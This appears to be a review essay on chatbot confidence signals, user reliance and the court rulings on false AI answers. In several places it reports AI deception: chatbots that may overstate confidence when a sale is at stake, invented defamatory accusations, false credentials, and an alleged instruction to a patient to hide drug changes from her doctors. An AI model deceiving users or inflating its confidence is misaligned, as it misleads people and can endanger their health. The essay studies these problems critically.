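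Testers can check a chatbot's stated confidence without taking its word for it, by collecting answers it labelled "90% sure", comparing them with outside sources and counting how many are right. If about 90% are, that count gives people a reason to trust the label. People can trust a barometer on the same basis, even though it doesn't understand rain. *Position* notes that a model can't do this scoring itself, because the scoring requires a source of truth outside the model.

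Checking a chatbot's stated confidence takes a fairly large number of answers. Even if a "90%" label is perfectly calibrated, about one in four samples of ten such answers will contain eight or fewer correct ones. With 100 answers, the share that are correct will typically be within about three points of 90%. Few users could check so many, and most never learn which answers were wrong, so they depend on developers or independent testers to do it. Some questions, such as whether to leave a job, may never have an outcome that anyone could score.

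A good record also applies only to questions like the ones in it. GPT-5's hedges, the percentages in African languages and the results of CalibSFT all became less dependable when the language or type of question changed. A new version of the model needs a new record. Users are therefore least able to rely on stated confidence about unfamiliar, untested subjects, where they would most like to use it.

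Deliberate deception is a harder problem. A chatbot might report its confidence accurately in neutral tests but exaggerate it when a business wants to close a sale, and a record from neutral tests would not reveal this. Testers can add pressure, as Ren and colleagues did, but only the kinds they think of. Ren and colleagues also treat a model's answers in neutral settings as its beliefs, so a model that told the same lie in every setting would be classed as honest but mistaken. Comparing its answers with the facts would show that they were false, but not whether the model was lying.

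The philosophers Michael Townsen Hicks, James Humphries and Joe Slater made a more radical objection in a 2024 paper titled *ChatGPT is bullshit*. They take the term from Harry Frankfurt, who used it for speech produced without concern for truth. Liars have to pay attention to the truth to hide it. They argue that a language model produces text that resembles human writing whether or not it is true, so its false statements are neither lies nor honest mistakes. If they are right, a chatbot that says it is "90% sure" isn't sincerely reporting its confidence either.

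Ren and colleagues' working definition of belief partly answers the charge that chatbots are indifferent to the truth. If a model consistently gives one figure when asked plainly and another when a false one would be convenient, it is responding to more than what sounds plausible. This doesn't prove that it intends to deceive, because the researchers wrote scenarios in which a false statement would mislead someone and did not test for intent separately. The charge also fits pretraining better than it fits later training that rewards correct answers and accurate confidence. Such training can tie a model's statements to the truth whether or not the model cares about it.

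A user deciding whether to check an answer may need only the kind of reliability a barometer has. The objection matters more on subjects where nobody has tested the chatbot. An adviser who cares about the truth has a reason to admit knowing too little about a new subject, but a chatbot indifferent to the truth will do so only if its training happens to carry over to that subject.

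## Do confidence signals, sources and added effort help users tell right from wrong?

An accurate statement of confidence helps users only if they understand it and act on it. Designers can show a chatbot's uncertainty by having it hedge some answers and not others, display a confidence percentage, highlight uncertain passages or link to sources. They can also slow users down before they accept an answer. As with warnings, a measure improves discrimination only if it widens the gap between how often users accept right answers and how often they accept wrong ones.

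### Doubt in words

The simplest design puts a hedge at the start of a doubtful answer. *I'm Not Sure, But…* (Kim, Liao and colleagues, 2024) tested two kinds of hedge on 404 people, who each answered eight yes-or-no medical questions. Most participants also saw answers from a fictional AI search engine, which was right on half the questions, and they could use any other source. For some of them, half of the AI's answers began with a first-person hedge ("I'm not sure, but it seems to me"), and for others, half began with an impersonal one ("It's not clear, but it seems like").

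| What participants saw | Right answers overall | When the AI was right | When the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI without hedges | 63.9% | 88.5% | 33.0% |
| AI with "I'm not sure, but…" | 72.8% | 90.2% | 47.8% |
| AI with "It's not clear, but…" | 67.9% | 88.7% | 40.1% |
| No AI | 74.2% | 77.9% | 64.7% |

(The figures are estimates from separate statistical models, so the last two columns do not average exactly to the overall one.)

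The first-person hedge lowered agreement with the AI from 80.9% to 74.8% and raised accuracy by about nine percentage points. The impersonal hedge also lowered agreement and raised accuracy, but those changes could be due to chance. The accuracy gain from the first-person hedge seems to have come entirely from questions the AI got wrong, with no loss on the others, although this breakdown was exploratory.

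That looks like better discrimination, even though the hedges gave no information about which answers were wrong. Kim and colleagues assigned them at random, so the AI hedged right answers as often as wrong ones. But the hedges led people to check other sources. Participants in the first-person group said they had searched the internet for 34% of hedged answers and 23% of unhedged ones. Even an uninformative hedge can therefore prompt people to check an answer, as long as they have somewhere to check it.

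Although the impersonal hedge had less effect on its group overall, it made more difference to whether people agreed with the hedged answers. People agreed with hedged answers about 14 percentage points less often than with unhedged ones when the hedge was impersonal, and 6 points less often when it was in the first person. One explanation is that "I'm not sure" made people warier of the whole system. When the AI gave a wrong answer without a hedge, participants in the first-person group still got the question right 44% of the time, compared with 33% in each of the other two groups that had the AI. The first-person group was also less willing to use the system in future, and one participant in it complained that the system was "very non-committal".

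Hedges would do less good in a more accurate chatbot. In the impersonal group, a hedge raised people's accuracy by about 15 points when the AI was wrong and lowered it by about 12 when the AI was right. Suppose a chatbot gets ten of 100 answers wrong and hedges 20, including eight of the wrong ones. At those rates, the hedges would help people avoid about 1.2 errors but lead them to make about 1.4 new ones. At the first-person rates, people would avoid about 0.7 errors and make about 0.4 new ones. People might respond more strongly once they learned that hedged answers were more often wrong, but even a good signal loses most of its benefit if people read the hedge and rely on the answer anyway.

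In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) showed 301 people answers from GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and GPT-4o and asked how likely each answer was to be right. When the models gave their usual explanations, people's estimates barely distinguished right answers from wrong ones. Given one of each, people rated the right one higher about 60% of the time, while the models' token probabilities, a measure of their internal confidence, were higher for the right one 75% to 78% of the time. People also generally overestimated the models' accuracy on multiple-choice questions.

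The wording of an answer changed these estimates a good deal. People were most confident in answers that began "I am sure", less confident in those that began "I am somewhat sure", and least confident in those that began "I am not sure". They were also more confident in long explanations than in short ones (a median of 115 words versus 34 for GPT-3.5), but the extra length did not help them tell right answers from wrong ones.

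Steyvers and colleagues then simulated a chatbot whose wording matched its token probabilities by keeping only the ratings in which the two happened to agree. In those ratings, people's confidence was closer to the models' accuracy and better distinguished right answers from wrong ones. Nobody used a chatbot that hedged this way throughout, so the experiment does not show what people would do after using one for a week.

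The matched wording also did not improve people's own answers. In the multiple-choice experiments, participants chose the model's answer 82% of the time. When they chose a different answer, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of those questions. They could tell that an answer was doubtful but had nothing better to replace it with. Hedges did raise accuracy in Kim and colleagues' medical experiment, where people could search the web.

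### Labels and percentages

A confidence label or percentage is harder to overlook than a hedge. Earlier research on simpler AI systems made such signals look promising. *Too Sure for Our Own Good*, by Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues, cites a 2020 experiment in which people followed an AI more when it showed confidence above 80% and were more sceptical below 60%, which is sensible only if the numbers are accurate.

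Fregosi and colleagues tested how the calibration of confidence labels affects accuracy by giving 184 people 20 hard logic puzzles. Participants answered each puzzle alone, then saw advice from a simulated AI with a high, medium or low confidence label, and could change their answer. The advice was right for ten puzzles. The researchers called a label well calibrated if it was high for right advice or low for wrong advice, and badly calibrated if the reverse was true. Participants' accuracy rose by 20 percentage points after well-calibrated advice, but by only two after badly calibrated advice.

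People followed the labels even when the labels were misleading. They gave up right answers more often when wrong advice was labeled "high" than when it was labeled "low". When right advice was labeled "low", people who needed it rejected it more often than they accepted it.

The 20-point gain doesn't measure the benefit of adding accurate labels, because no participant saw advice without labels. The AI was also right about twice as often as people working alone in a pilot study, so some of the gain would have come from the advice itself. Each participant saw eight well-calibrated labels mixed with seven badly calibrated ones. Someone who accepted all advice marked "high" and rejected all advice marked "low" would have decided correctly in eight cases out of 15, barely better than chance. The experiment does show that labels influence people's decisions, so they can do as much harm as good.

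Fregosi and colleagues mention a contrary result by Vodrahalli, Gerstenberg and Zou (2022), who found that making an AI appear more confident than it was sometimes improved people's accuracy. This can happen when people give good advice too little weight. But a chatbot that exaggerated its confidence to correct for this would be dishonest in the sense that matters here, and it would mislead people more on the questions it got wrong.

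The largest study of confidence signals for chatbots asked first what people take "confidence" to mean. Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026), in *When Should I Trust This?*, interviewed eight American chatbot users aged 16 to 29 and showed them designs with labels and percentages. All eight wanted to know how confident a chatbot was, but they understood the figure in different ways:

- the chance that the answer is right
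- the share of the answer that is accurate
- how much of the answer comes from the source it cites
- a sign that the chatbot has already checked its answer

Several people moved between these readings during a single interview. The differences matter when deciding whether to check an answer. If "85% confident" means a 15% chance of error, a two-minute check that catches 80% of errors is worth making whenever a mistake would waste more than about 17 minutes. But one interviewee took high confidence to mean "you double-checked, you verified" and saw no need to check again. Eight interviews are too few to show how common each reading is, but they do show that even a perfectly calibrated percentage can mislead.

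Warren and colleagues then surveyed 1,000 American adults who used AI at least monthly. For health or medical advice, 79% said it would be important to know when a chatbot was not confident. Yet asking the chatbot for its confidence was one of their least common ways of checking answers. They more often searched online or read the sources the chatbot provided.

Finally, 5,151 people each looked at one screenshot of a conversation about caring for a snake plant, a physics calculation or the dose of a blood-pressure drug. The answer was either right or wrong. It came with a confidence label, a percentage, a more prominent "bubble", source icons, source icons with confident or doubtful wording, or none of these. Any confidence signal was high for some people and low for others, whether or not the answer was right.

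The signals had little effect. On a scale from 1 (completely inaccurate) to 5 (completely accurate), people rated answers with a high-confidence signal 3.77 on average and answers with a low-confidence signal 3.62. In the percentage format, those signals were 85% and 30%. Taken literally, 30% meant the answer was probably wrong, but even low-confidence answers averaged well above the middle of the scale. People rated right answers only slightly higher than wrong ones, at 3.78 and 3.63, and the signals shifted ratings of both similarly. Most interviewees had preferred percentages to labels, but in the experiment percentages earned slightly less initial trust than any other format.

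When Warren and colleagues told participants whether the answer was right, the type of confidence signal no longer affected their trust, while correctness had a very large effect. This is weak evidence against confidence signals, since people who already know whether an answer is right don't need a clue. The result does suggest that these signals do little to protect a chatbot's reputation after a mistake, although interviewees had expected a low-confidence label to soften their disappointment.

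The small effects before that point are more discouraging, but they concern first impressions of a stranger's conversation. Participants had no decision to make, could not look anything up and had no experience of whether this chatbot's "high" labels were accurate. Fregosi's participants, who had puzzles to solve, responded much more to labels. Neither experiment followed people who used the same signals for weeks and sometimes found out whether the signals had been accurate.

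### Marking the doubtful passages

A single confidence score for a whole answer does not show which sentence is wrong. One person Warren and colleagues interviewed suggested that the chatbot put uncertain parts in bold and ask users to fact-check them. Kim and colleagues cite two 2023 studies that had already tried highlighting uncertain parts, one by Spatharioti and colleagues on AI search and one by Vasconcelos and colleagues on code completion. Kim and colleagues read both as support for showing uncertainty, particularly where the underlying estimates are well calibrated. Warren and colleagues describe later work by Do and colleagues in which highlighting text according to its factual reliability made answers easier to validate and raised trust.

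The highlighting that Bo, Wan and Anderson tested on logic questions was less successful, because people who saw it accepted less wrong advice but apparently less right advice too. This may be because the colours marked the words the model was least certain of, and that uncertainty may concern only the phrasing. Highlighting based on a check of the facts would avoid this problem, but a person or a tool has to check them first. Higher trust also does not show that people accepted the right answers.

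### Explanations and sources

Chatbots usually give reasons for their answers, and many now attach links. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) separated the effects of the two in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*. They had 308 people answer difficult factual questions, such as whether more than two thirds of South America's population live in Brazil, with help from a fictional model called Theta. Theta's answers were right half the time and came with an explanation, three links, both or neither.

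| Theta's answer came with | Accepted when right | Accepted when wrong | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing else | 67.2% | 78.2% | −11.0 points |
| An explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | −4.6 points |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | +5.2 points |
| An explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% | +3.0 points |

The first difference is negative because the researchers picked questions that most people get wrong, so Theta's false answers were more plausible than its true ones. Explanations made people accept more of its true answers and more of its false ones. The increase was larger for true answers, but Kim and colleagues do not report a significant difference between the two increases.

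In the maze experiments of Vasconcelos and colleagues, explanations helped people because every wrong one visibly ran into a wall. Errors in Theta's explanations were rarely that easy to see. On a scale from 1 to 7, participants rated the justifications for its right answers 5.52 on average and those for its wrong answers 5.51. Sun (2026), in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, adds that an explanation can be readable and persuasive without reflecting how the model reached its answer. A reader who follows every step may therefore learn little about how reliable the answer is.

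Sources did help people tell right answers from wrong ones. When links were present, people accepted fewer wrong answers and slightly more right ones. The increase for right answers could be due to chance, but the difference between the two changes is unlikely to be. Forty-five participants wrote that they had rejected Theta's answer when it conflicted with the linked pages.

However, 189 of the 308 participants never opened a link, and 45 opened one on all four questions that had them. When Theta was wrong, people who opened a link gave the right answer 37% of the time, compared with 24% for those who saw links but left them closed. People chose whether to click, so those who did may have been more careful and done better anyway. The earlier examples of checking assumed that a check finds four errors in five, but on hard questions like these, people who opened links evidently found fewer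 than two in five.

The links were also unusually good. Kim and colleagues took them from Perplexity, an AI search engine, and found that all were real, relevant and mostly accurate. They cite other research in which popular AI search engines often gave inaccurate sources and unsupported statements. A user who opened a misleading page would be less able to judge an answer than the participants were.

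Links can also make an answer seem more credible even when nobody reads them. When Theta gave a wrong answer with no explanation, adding sources raised people's confidence in their own final answer from 4.92 to 5.43 out of 7 and made them less likely to want to ask a follow-up question. One participant wrote that answers with sources felt more credible. A participant in the earlier medical experiment had assumed that an answer was right if the title of a link agreed with it. Sources led people to accept fewer wrong answers, but also made them more confident in the answers they gave.

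Interviewees in Warren and colleagues' study wanted the chatbot to show the passage that supports each claim, so that they could check it without leaving the page. This might narrow the gap by making checking easier, which is what helped people in the mazes, but only if the chatbot quotes the source correctly. Warren and colleagues cite evidence that people engage more with sources when the supporting text appears in a drop-down panel than when they have to follow a link.

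Unintended contradictions within an answer also helped people reject wrong answers. For example, Theta answered "yes" to the question about Brazil, then gave populations of about 213 million for the country and about 430 million for the continent, which makes Brazil's share about half. Three of Theta's twelve explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves in this way. People accepted 70% of those wrong answers, compared with 83% when the explanation was consistent.

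This comparison is weaker than the one for sources, because the contradictory explanations belonged to particular questions, which may have been easier to answer correctly. None of the explanations for right answers contained a contradiction, so the experiment did not test whether people would reject a right answer because of a slip in its reasoning. Kim and colleagues suggest that chatbots could point out such inconsistencies to users. If developers instead train models to write more consistently without making them more accurate, users will lose one of the few signs of error they can see for themselves.

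The value of an explanation or a source depends on how often the chatbot is wrong. If Theta had been right nine times in ten and people had accepted its answers at the same rates, they would have given about 63 right answers in 100 with the bare answer, 69 with sources, 72 with an explanation and 74 with both. Explanations would then have led to more right answers than sources alone, even though they also made people accept more errors. A developer who tested only for right answers would therefore choose explanations. But sources would be more useful to someone asking about a drug dose, because one wrong answer could outweigh many right ones.

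### Making people think first

A designer can also make people work before they accept an answer. Zana Buçinca and colleagues (2021) ran an experiment on such "cognitive forcing" measures, for example making people commit to their own decision before they see the AI's. Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Is That Clear?*, summarise this research as showing that encouraging deliberation can reduce overreliance, but that people rate such measures less favourably.

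Later experiments suggest that answering first is not enough. Fregosi's participants committed to an answer to every puzzle and still followed confident wrong advice. Many people in Jones and colleagues' experiments did the same, and some abandoned a right answer they had been almost certain of. Answering first gives people something to compare the advice with, but they still have to work out which of the two is wrong. Requiring people to answer first should therefore work best where they know enough to find the error when they look for it.

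Poor ratings are a practical problem because people can switch to a chatbot that does not interrupt them. Checking sources also takes time. In Kim and colleagues' experiment with Theta, people spent about two minutes on a question when they opened a source and one minute when they did not.

Suppose a forced pause of 30 seconds leads people to catch a fifth of the errors they would otherwise miss. If they pause at each of 100 answers containing ten such errors, the pauses take 50 minutes and catch two errors on average, so they save time only if a missed error wastes more than 25 minutes. If the chatbot pauses people only at 20 answers that contain eight of the errors, the pauses take ten minutes and catch 1.6 errors on average, so they save time if a missed error wastes more than about six minutes. Pauses are therefore much easier to justify if the chatbot can identify the answers most likely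 to be wrong.

### Chatbots that adapt to the user

*CRiDiT* (Ding, Herbaut and Salinesi, 2026) presents a prototype meant to choose such moments. It keeps two running scores between 0 and 1. One estimates how far the user trusts the chatbot, mainly from whether they accept its answers, and the other estimates how trustworthy the chatbot is. If the trust score is higher than the trustworthiness score by more than a set threshold, the user sees a message to verify the output because the system can make mistakes. If it is lower by more than the threshold, the user sees a message that the system performs well in general and that they can rely on it.

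Fifteen people tried the prototype on hiring, financial or legal tasks, producing 144 recorded steps. In 26 of those steps, the prototype detected too much trust and showed only the warning, and the user's score stayed the same in 21 of the 26. That fits the weak results for general warnings, since the text was nearly the same and only the timing was new. But the study did not test whether adaptive warnings work, because a hidden researcher planted faults in the answers, judged how far each one reduced the chatbot's trustworthiness and decided when to add a further correction or explanation. Ding and colleagues say they cannot separate the effects of these interventions from the researcher's choices.

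To correct a user's trust, any such system needs a good estimate of the chatbot's reliability on the task at hand. The prototype in the trial instead based the chatbot's initial trustworthiness, 0.925, on its score on a general knowledge test. Every participant's initial trust was below that, at 0.66 on average, so the prototype classified them all as trusting the chatbot too little before they had asked it anything. It could therefore encourage a person with sensible doubts about a legal answer to rely on it. A chatbot that had a good estimate of its reliability on the task could simply show that estimate to the user.

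Chatbots more commonly adapt by asking clarifying questions. Before recommending a smart lock, for example, an assistant might ask whether the user wants to install it themselves. Such questions are meant to improve the answer rather than help users judge it, but Zheng and colleagues found that they affect how closely people read the answer. In their experiment, 180 people made everyday choices about shopping, travel and housing. Half answered two questions before each recommendation, and the other half received the recommendation straight away. Two of every three recommendations broke a requirement shown on the screen. For example, a lock might take two weeks to arrive when it had to be installed within one.

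People who had answered questions spent an average of 55 seconds reviewing a recommendation, compared with 81 seconds for the others. They accepted 76% of sound recommendations unchanged, compared with 61% for the others, and 52% of flawed ones, compared with 39%. The questions had therefore raised reliance on both sound and flawed recommendations, and the gap between the two acceptance rates was almost the same, at 24 points compared with 22.

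Some of that increase was reasonable. The assistant used people's replies to tailor its recommendations, while those who had answered no questions got options chosen at random and may have rejected some as a matter of taste. But people pointed out 23% of the errors in parts of the plan that a question had covered and 37% of the errors elsewhere, even though the requirement was on the screen in both cases. Taste does not easily explain that difference. Having told the assistant how they wanted the lock installed, people seem to have assumed that it would handle the installation correctly. Their general trust in the assistant was no higher than that of the group who had answered no questions, so a survey of trust would not have shown the change.

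Whether a question helps users spot errors may depend on its timing and purpose. Zheng and colleagues cite research in which questions that prompted people to reason about an answer helped them recognise flawed claims. A question such as "Does this delivery date meet your deadline?" directs attention to the answer. A question about preferences asked before the answer appears can leave people feeling that someone has already taken care of the matter.

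### The measures side by side

Percentages in this table are comparable only within a row, because tasks, participants and error rates differed between experiments. Arrows point from the version without the measure to the version with it.

| Measure | Tested by | Wrong answers accepted | Right answers rejected | Effort and other effects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "I'm not sure, but…" | Kim and colleagues, medical questions | 67% → 52% | 12% → 10%, no clear change | More web searches for hedged answers; less wish to use the system |
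| "It's not clear, but…" | Kim and colleagues, medical questions | 67% → 60%, could be chance | About 11% in both | More time spent on hedged answers |
| Wording matched to the model's confidence | Steyvers and colleagues, simulated from ratings | Not measured | Not measured | Better judgement of which answers were right, but no better answers |
| High, medium and low labels | Fregosi and colleagues | More when the label was high | More when the label was low | No comparison with unlabelled advice |
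| Labels, percentages and source icons | Warren and colleagues | Not measured | Not measured | Small changes in first impressions |
| Highlighting uncertain words | Bo, Wan and Anderson, logic questions | 56% → 38% | 34% → 48%, could be chance | No clear gain in final accuracy |
| Explanations | Kim and colleagues, factual questions | 78% → 83% | 33% → 22% | Fewer follow-up questions |
| Sources | Kim and colleagues, factual questions | 78% → 68% | 33% → 27%, could be chance | 11 to 30 seconds more per question; higher confidence even in wrong answers |
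| Contradictions in the explanation | Kim and colleagues, factual questions | 83% → 70% | Not tested | Not assigned at random |
| Forced deliberation | Buçinca and colleagues | Fewer | Depends on what people know | More effort and less favourable ratings |
| Warnings timed to the user's trust | Ding and colleagues | Not tested | Not tested | Trust score usually unchanged |
| Clarifying questions | Zheng and colleagues | 39% → 52% | 39% → 24%, partly from better fit | 26 seconds less reviewing; higher satisfaction |

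## Who is responsible when a warned user relies on a false answer?

Some users will act on false answers whatever warnings or signals a chatbot displays, and courts have begun to decide who bears the loss. A company can cite its warning to argue that readers had no reason to believe the answer, that the company took care, or that the user was careless. It can also try to exclude all liability in its terms of use.

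How well these arguments work depends on who is suing. A user who relied on an answer had the warning on the screen and chose to use the chatbot, but someone falsely accused of a crime in an answer may never have opened the chatbot.

### A journalist who did not believe the answer

*Walters v. OpenAI*, a defamation case in the American state of Georgia, began after the journalist Frederick Riehl asked ChatGPT to summarise a real lawsuit involving the Second Amendment Foundation, a gun-rights group. After several failed attempts, ChatGPT produced a summary containing an invented accusation that the radio host Mark Walters had embezzled the foundation's money. Walters sued OpenAI, even though Riehl, who sat on the foundation's board, had found the accusation suspicious and knew within 90 minutes that it was false.

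On 19 May 2025, Judge Tracie Cason ruled for OpenAI without a trial. The law professor Eric Goldman, in *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination*, describes three separate grounds for the decision:

- A reasonable reader in Riehl's position would not have taken the output as fact.
- Walters had not shown that OpenAI was at fault. He offered no evidence of what a careful publisher would have done differently. As a public figure he also had to prove "actual malice", meaning that OpenAI knew the statement was false or recklessly ignored whether it was true.
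- Walters could recover no damages. He conceded that he had suffered no loss, and he had not asked for a retraction, which he needed to do before claiming punitive damages.

The warnings contributed to the first two grounds. Cason wrote that ChatGPT had "repeatedly warned" Riehl that it could be inaccurate, according to MLex's *US judge hands win to OpenAI, finding Georgia radio host wasn't defamed* (2025). But Riehl also knew from experience that ChatGPT made things up, and that its training data predated the lawsuit. On the second ground, Cason counted OpenAI's efforts to warn users and reduce errors as evidence against actual malice.

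Walters would have lost even if ChatGPT had displayed no warnings, because the third ground did not depend on them. The ruling therefore gives little support to the idea that a notice is enough to protect a developer. Goldman observes that defamation lawsuits like this one would be pointless if disclaimers ruled out liability, but he thinks the case was too weak to draw many lessons from.

The first ground also depends heavily on who the reader was. Someone who saw the same notice but knew nothing about the foundation might have believed the accusation, just as most of the unsure participants in Jones and colleagues' experiments believed a model after a warning. The lawyer Nataly Tedone, writing for the legal blog Inforrm (2026), expects that as people trust AI more, it will become harder to defend the assumption that users won't take an answer as fact. Cases with more readers and a real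 loss may provide a better test. In March 2025, for example, Wolf River Electric sued Google over AI-generated statements about a nonexistent lawsuit against the company.

### Google's AI Overviews

A year after the Georgia ruling, a German court rejected a similar argument about what users should know. The case concerned AI Overviews, the generated summaries that Google shows with its search results. In January 2026, someone searched for the name of a Munich publisher's online shop together with the German word for a scam, which Google's autocomplete had suggested. The overview began with "Yes", described the business as known for dubious practices, listed the features of the supposed scam and advised readers what to do about it.

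Google's AI had apparently mixed up the publisher with other companies. None of the pages it linked to connected the publisher with those companies, and the article it listed as its first source did not mention the publisher.

The publisher and a subsidiary complained by letter on 2 February. Google replied that it could not process complaints at that address, so they complained again through its online form. Eight days after the first complaint, a search still produced a similar text.

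On 28 May 2026, the Regional Court of Munich I prohibited Google from repeating most of the statements, with a fine of up to €250,000 for each violation. The court held Google directly liable because the overview was Google's own statement (LG München I, 2026). An ordinary search engine finds other people's pages, and German courts require its operator to act only after a complaint about an obvious violation. The overview, however, evaluated and combined content from other people's pages in new words, using a program that Google alone controlled.

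The court accepted some of the publishers' complaints but refused to ban a claim that they worked with a particular debt-collection firm, because they had not shown that it was false.

Google's lawyers argued that users could check the overview against its links and generally knew that they had to, because nobody should blindly trust AI-generated information. The judges accepted that this might be true, but held that liability for a statement does not normally disappear because readers could disprove it through further research. They compared the overview to a newspaper headline. A publisher can be liable for a headline that makes sense by itself, even if the article inside corrects the impression it gives.

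Reports differ on whether Google had warned users. PPC Land, a marketing news site, reports that Google relied on a label identifying the text as AI-generated and that the court found it insufficient. Vetrugno writes in *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?* that the overview carried no visible warning.

The judgment supports Vetrugno. The court describes a heading that read "Overview with AI" and a menu that opened a box with more information about the source. But it found that the overview contained no indication that its content might be unreliable, so users normally had no reason to check. The argument it rejected was about links and users' general knowledge. The heading showed that AI had written the text but did not warn readers that the text might be false.

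The court therefore did not decide whether a clear warning would have protected Google. Its comparison with headlines suggests that a warning might not have helped, because readers can check a statement whether or not a notice tells them to. But the judges also cited the lack of a warning as a reason for their decision, so a court might decide differently if a company displays one.

They added that the overview would lose much of the usefulness Google claimed for it if everyone treated it as unreliable and checked every link. Checking the links may also fail to show whether an answer is true. The Decoder's *Landmark German ruling declares Google's AI Overviews are Google's own words* (2026) cites an analysis by the AI company Oumi in which 91% of AI Overviews were correct, but the linked sources did not support 56% of the correct ones. A user who checked the links, as Google advised, would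 often have found no support for a true answer.

The Georgia and Munich rulings conflict less than they appear to. Walters had to prove fault because he wanted damages, while the publishers wanted an order making Google stop, which they could get under German law without proving fault. Riehl's disbelief was central in Georgia, while the Munich court considered how an ordinary reader would understand the text.

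The Munich decision is also provisional, because the court made it in fast-track proceedings. According to The Decoder's *Google appeals ruling that made it directly liable*, Google said it planned to appeal and that the case concerned "specific and narrow errors". Bavaria's official copy of the judgment listed no appeal ruling at the end of August.

### A company's own chatbot

A business that puts a chatbot on its website has a weaker case for blaming the user, because customers use the chatbot to ask about the business itself. The German company Aesthetify offers cosmetic treatments by two doctors known publicly as Dr. Rick and Dr. Nick. In April 2025, its chatbot answered three questions about their qualifications by calling them specialists in plastic and aesthetic surgery, in aesthetic medicine and in aesthetic treatments, and it offered an appointment at the end of each answer. Neither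 doctor had a specialist qualification, and two of the three titles do not exist.

The consumer association Verbraucherzentrale NRW sued the company, and on 12 May 2026 the Higher Regional Court of Hamm ruled in the association's favour (case 4 UKl 3/25). The company argued that the chatbot worked autonomously and that its developer had trained it only on the company's own correct information. In its judgment, which the association has published, the court treated the chatbot as a technical tool under the company's control. After the complaint, the company had stopped the false answers by adding an instruction and a filter for the word "specialist". The judges thought it could have done this before launch, because patients were bound to ask about qualifications.

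Aesthetify also argued that consumers know chatbots make mistakes and check their answers. The judges replied that general experience does not support this. They said many consumers especially trust a computer's answers because they think machines make fewer errors than people. They added that a company that expected its customers to distrust its chatbot would hardly have installed it.

The judges cited no research for this, and the evidence on users is more mixed than they suggest. Most regular users in Pyae's survey said they check, but in Yazan and colleagues' experiment, nearly a third of participants never looked beyond AI sources. A company that assumes its customers will check would therefore be wrong about many of them. The court left open whether a company would also be liable for a false answer that a user provoked with leading questions.

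The Hamm ruling isn't final either. The court allowed an appeal to the Federal Court of Justice, Germany's highest court for civil cases, and CMS's *Verbraucherzentrale Nordrhein-Westfalen e.V.v. Aesthetify GmbH* (2026) still listed the case as not final in June. Vetrugno expects the Federal Court to take up the question, but the company must first file an appeal.

A Canadian tribunal had reached a similar conclusion in 2024, in *Moffatt v. Air Canada*. The airline's chatbot wrongly told a passenger that it was possible to claim a bereavement discount after travelling. As Blanchard and colleagues explain, the tribunal rejected the airline's argument that the chatbot was a separate entity, and held the airline responsible even though the correct information was elsewhere on its website. DLA Piper's *The emerging common law of chatbots* (2026) describes the Canadian and Hamm decisions as early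 signs that judges will treat a chatbot's statements like any other text on a company's website.

In both cases, a customer could have found the correct information on the same site, but the tribunal and the court did not make customers responsible for comparing one part of the company's website with another. This principle is too narrow to make OpenAI responsible for every false date in ChatGPT, since it concerns companies like an airline, which knows its own refund policy and can test its chatbot on it.

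### Lawyers who filed invented citations

Users can also be responsible to other people for an answer they pass on. Courts in several countries have sanctioned lawyers for filing citations that a chatbot had invented. According to Blanchard and colleagues, judges treated these filings as failures to verify and did not accept the chatbot's error as an excuse.

In the best-known case, *Mata v. Avianca*, a federal judge in New York fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000 in 2023. One of the lawyers had asked ChatGPT whether a case it had supplied was real, and it had answered yes. Looking up the case in a legal database would have been a much better check.

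A lawyer has the training, the tools and a professional duty to check a citation. The client and the court did not choose to rely on a chatbot and may not know the lawyer used one. These rulings therefore give little reason to hold a patient equally responsible for failing to check a medical answer.

### Two medical lawsuits

Scott Winters, the former pastor from Florida whose embolism was described earlier, sued OpenAI and Sam Altman in San Francisco on 22 July 2026. CBS News' *ChatGPT's medical advice nearly killed a Florida man, lawsuit against OpenAI claims* reports that he accuses ChatGPT of practising medicine without a licence and OpenAI of putting engagement and profit before safety. OpenAI responds that ChatGPT is not intended to replace medical professionals.

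Bowen Wan, an Amazon software engineer with epilepsy, died in February 2026. Her parents filed a second suit in California in late October, alleging that ChatGPT designed a schedule for reducing the drug that controlled her seizures (Law360, *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT*). According to the complaint, she went from 400 milligrams a day to none (EconoTimes, *Parents Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Helped Daughter Stop Epilepsy Drug*, 2026). No court has tested the claim that this contributed to her death. Her parents also allege that ChatGPT advised her to hide the changes from her doctors (Free Press Journal, *OpenAI Sued By Parents Of Amazon Engineer With Epilepsy Who Died*).

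Both suits concern users who could have read OpenAI's warnings, so they may test those warnings more directly than *Walters* did. OpenAI can point out that it tells users to check important information and not to use ChatGPT in place of a professional. But if the allegations are true, ChatGPT's answers encouraged users to do the opposite. A user may see a notice that recommends checking, but also an answer that calls the symptoms harmless, and the answer is longer, more specific and about the user's own body. A court that considers only whether a warning was on the screen would miss this conflict.

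The allegations may also be incomplete or wrong. A complaint can leave out advice to see a doctor that appeared elsewhere in a long conversation. The claimants will have to show that the answers caused the harm. Without ChatGPT, Winters might still have delayed seeking help, and Wan might still have reduced her medication.

### What European legislation adds

Article 50 of the EU's AI Act requires providers of AI systems to make sure people know they are dealing with an AI, unless this is obvious. Providers must also mark AI-generated content so that software can recognise it. As adopted in 2024, the Act applies these duties from 2 August 2026. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed delaying the marking duty for systems already on the market, but not the duty to tell people they are dealing with an AI.

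These duties do little for a user who already knows that ChatGPT is an AI. Article 50 does not require a developer to tell users how often a chatbot's answers are wrong or which ones to doubt. A label like Google's "Overview with AI" may help a company meet its disclosure duty without giving readers any reason to check a particular statement.

The Act also does not replace the lawsuits described above. The Munich court noted that the Act lets people complain to a supervisory authority and leaves their rights under national law intact.

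The EU's new Product Liability Directive matters more to people who are injured. It treats software, including AI systems, as a product, and makes the manufacturer liable for harm from a defect without requiring the injured person to prove negligence. It is due to apply to products that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026.

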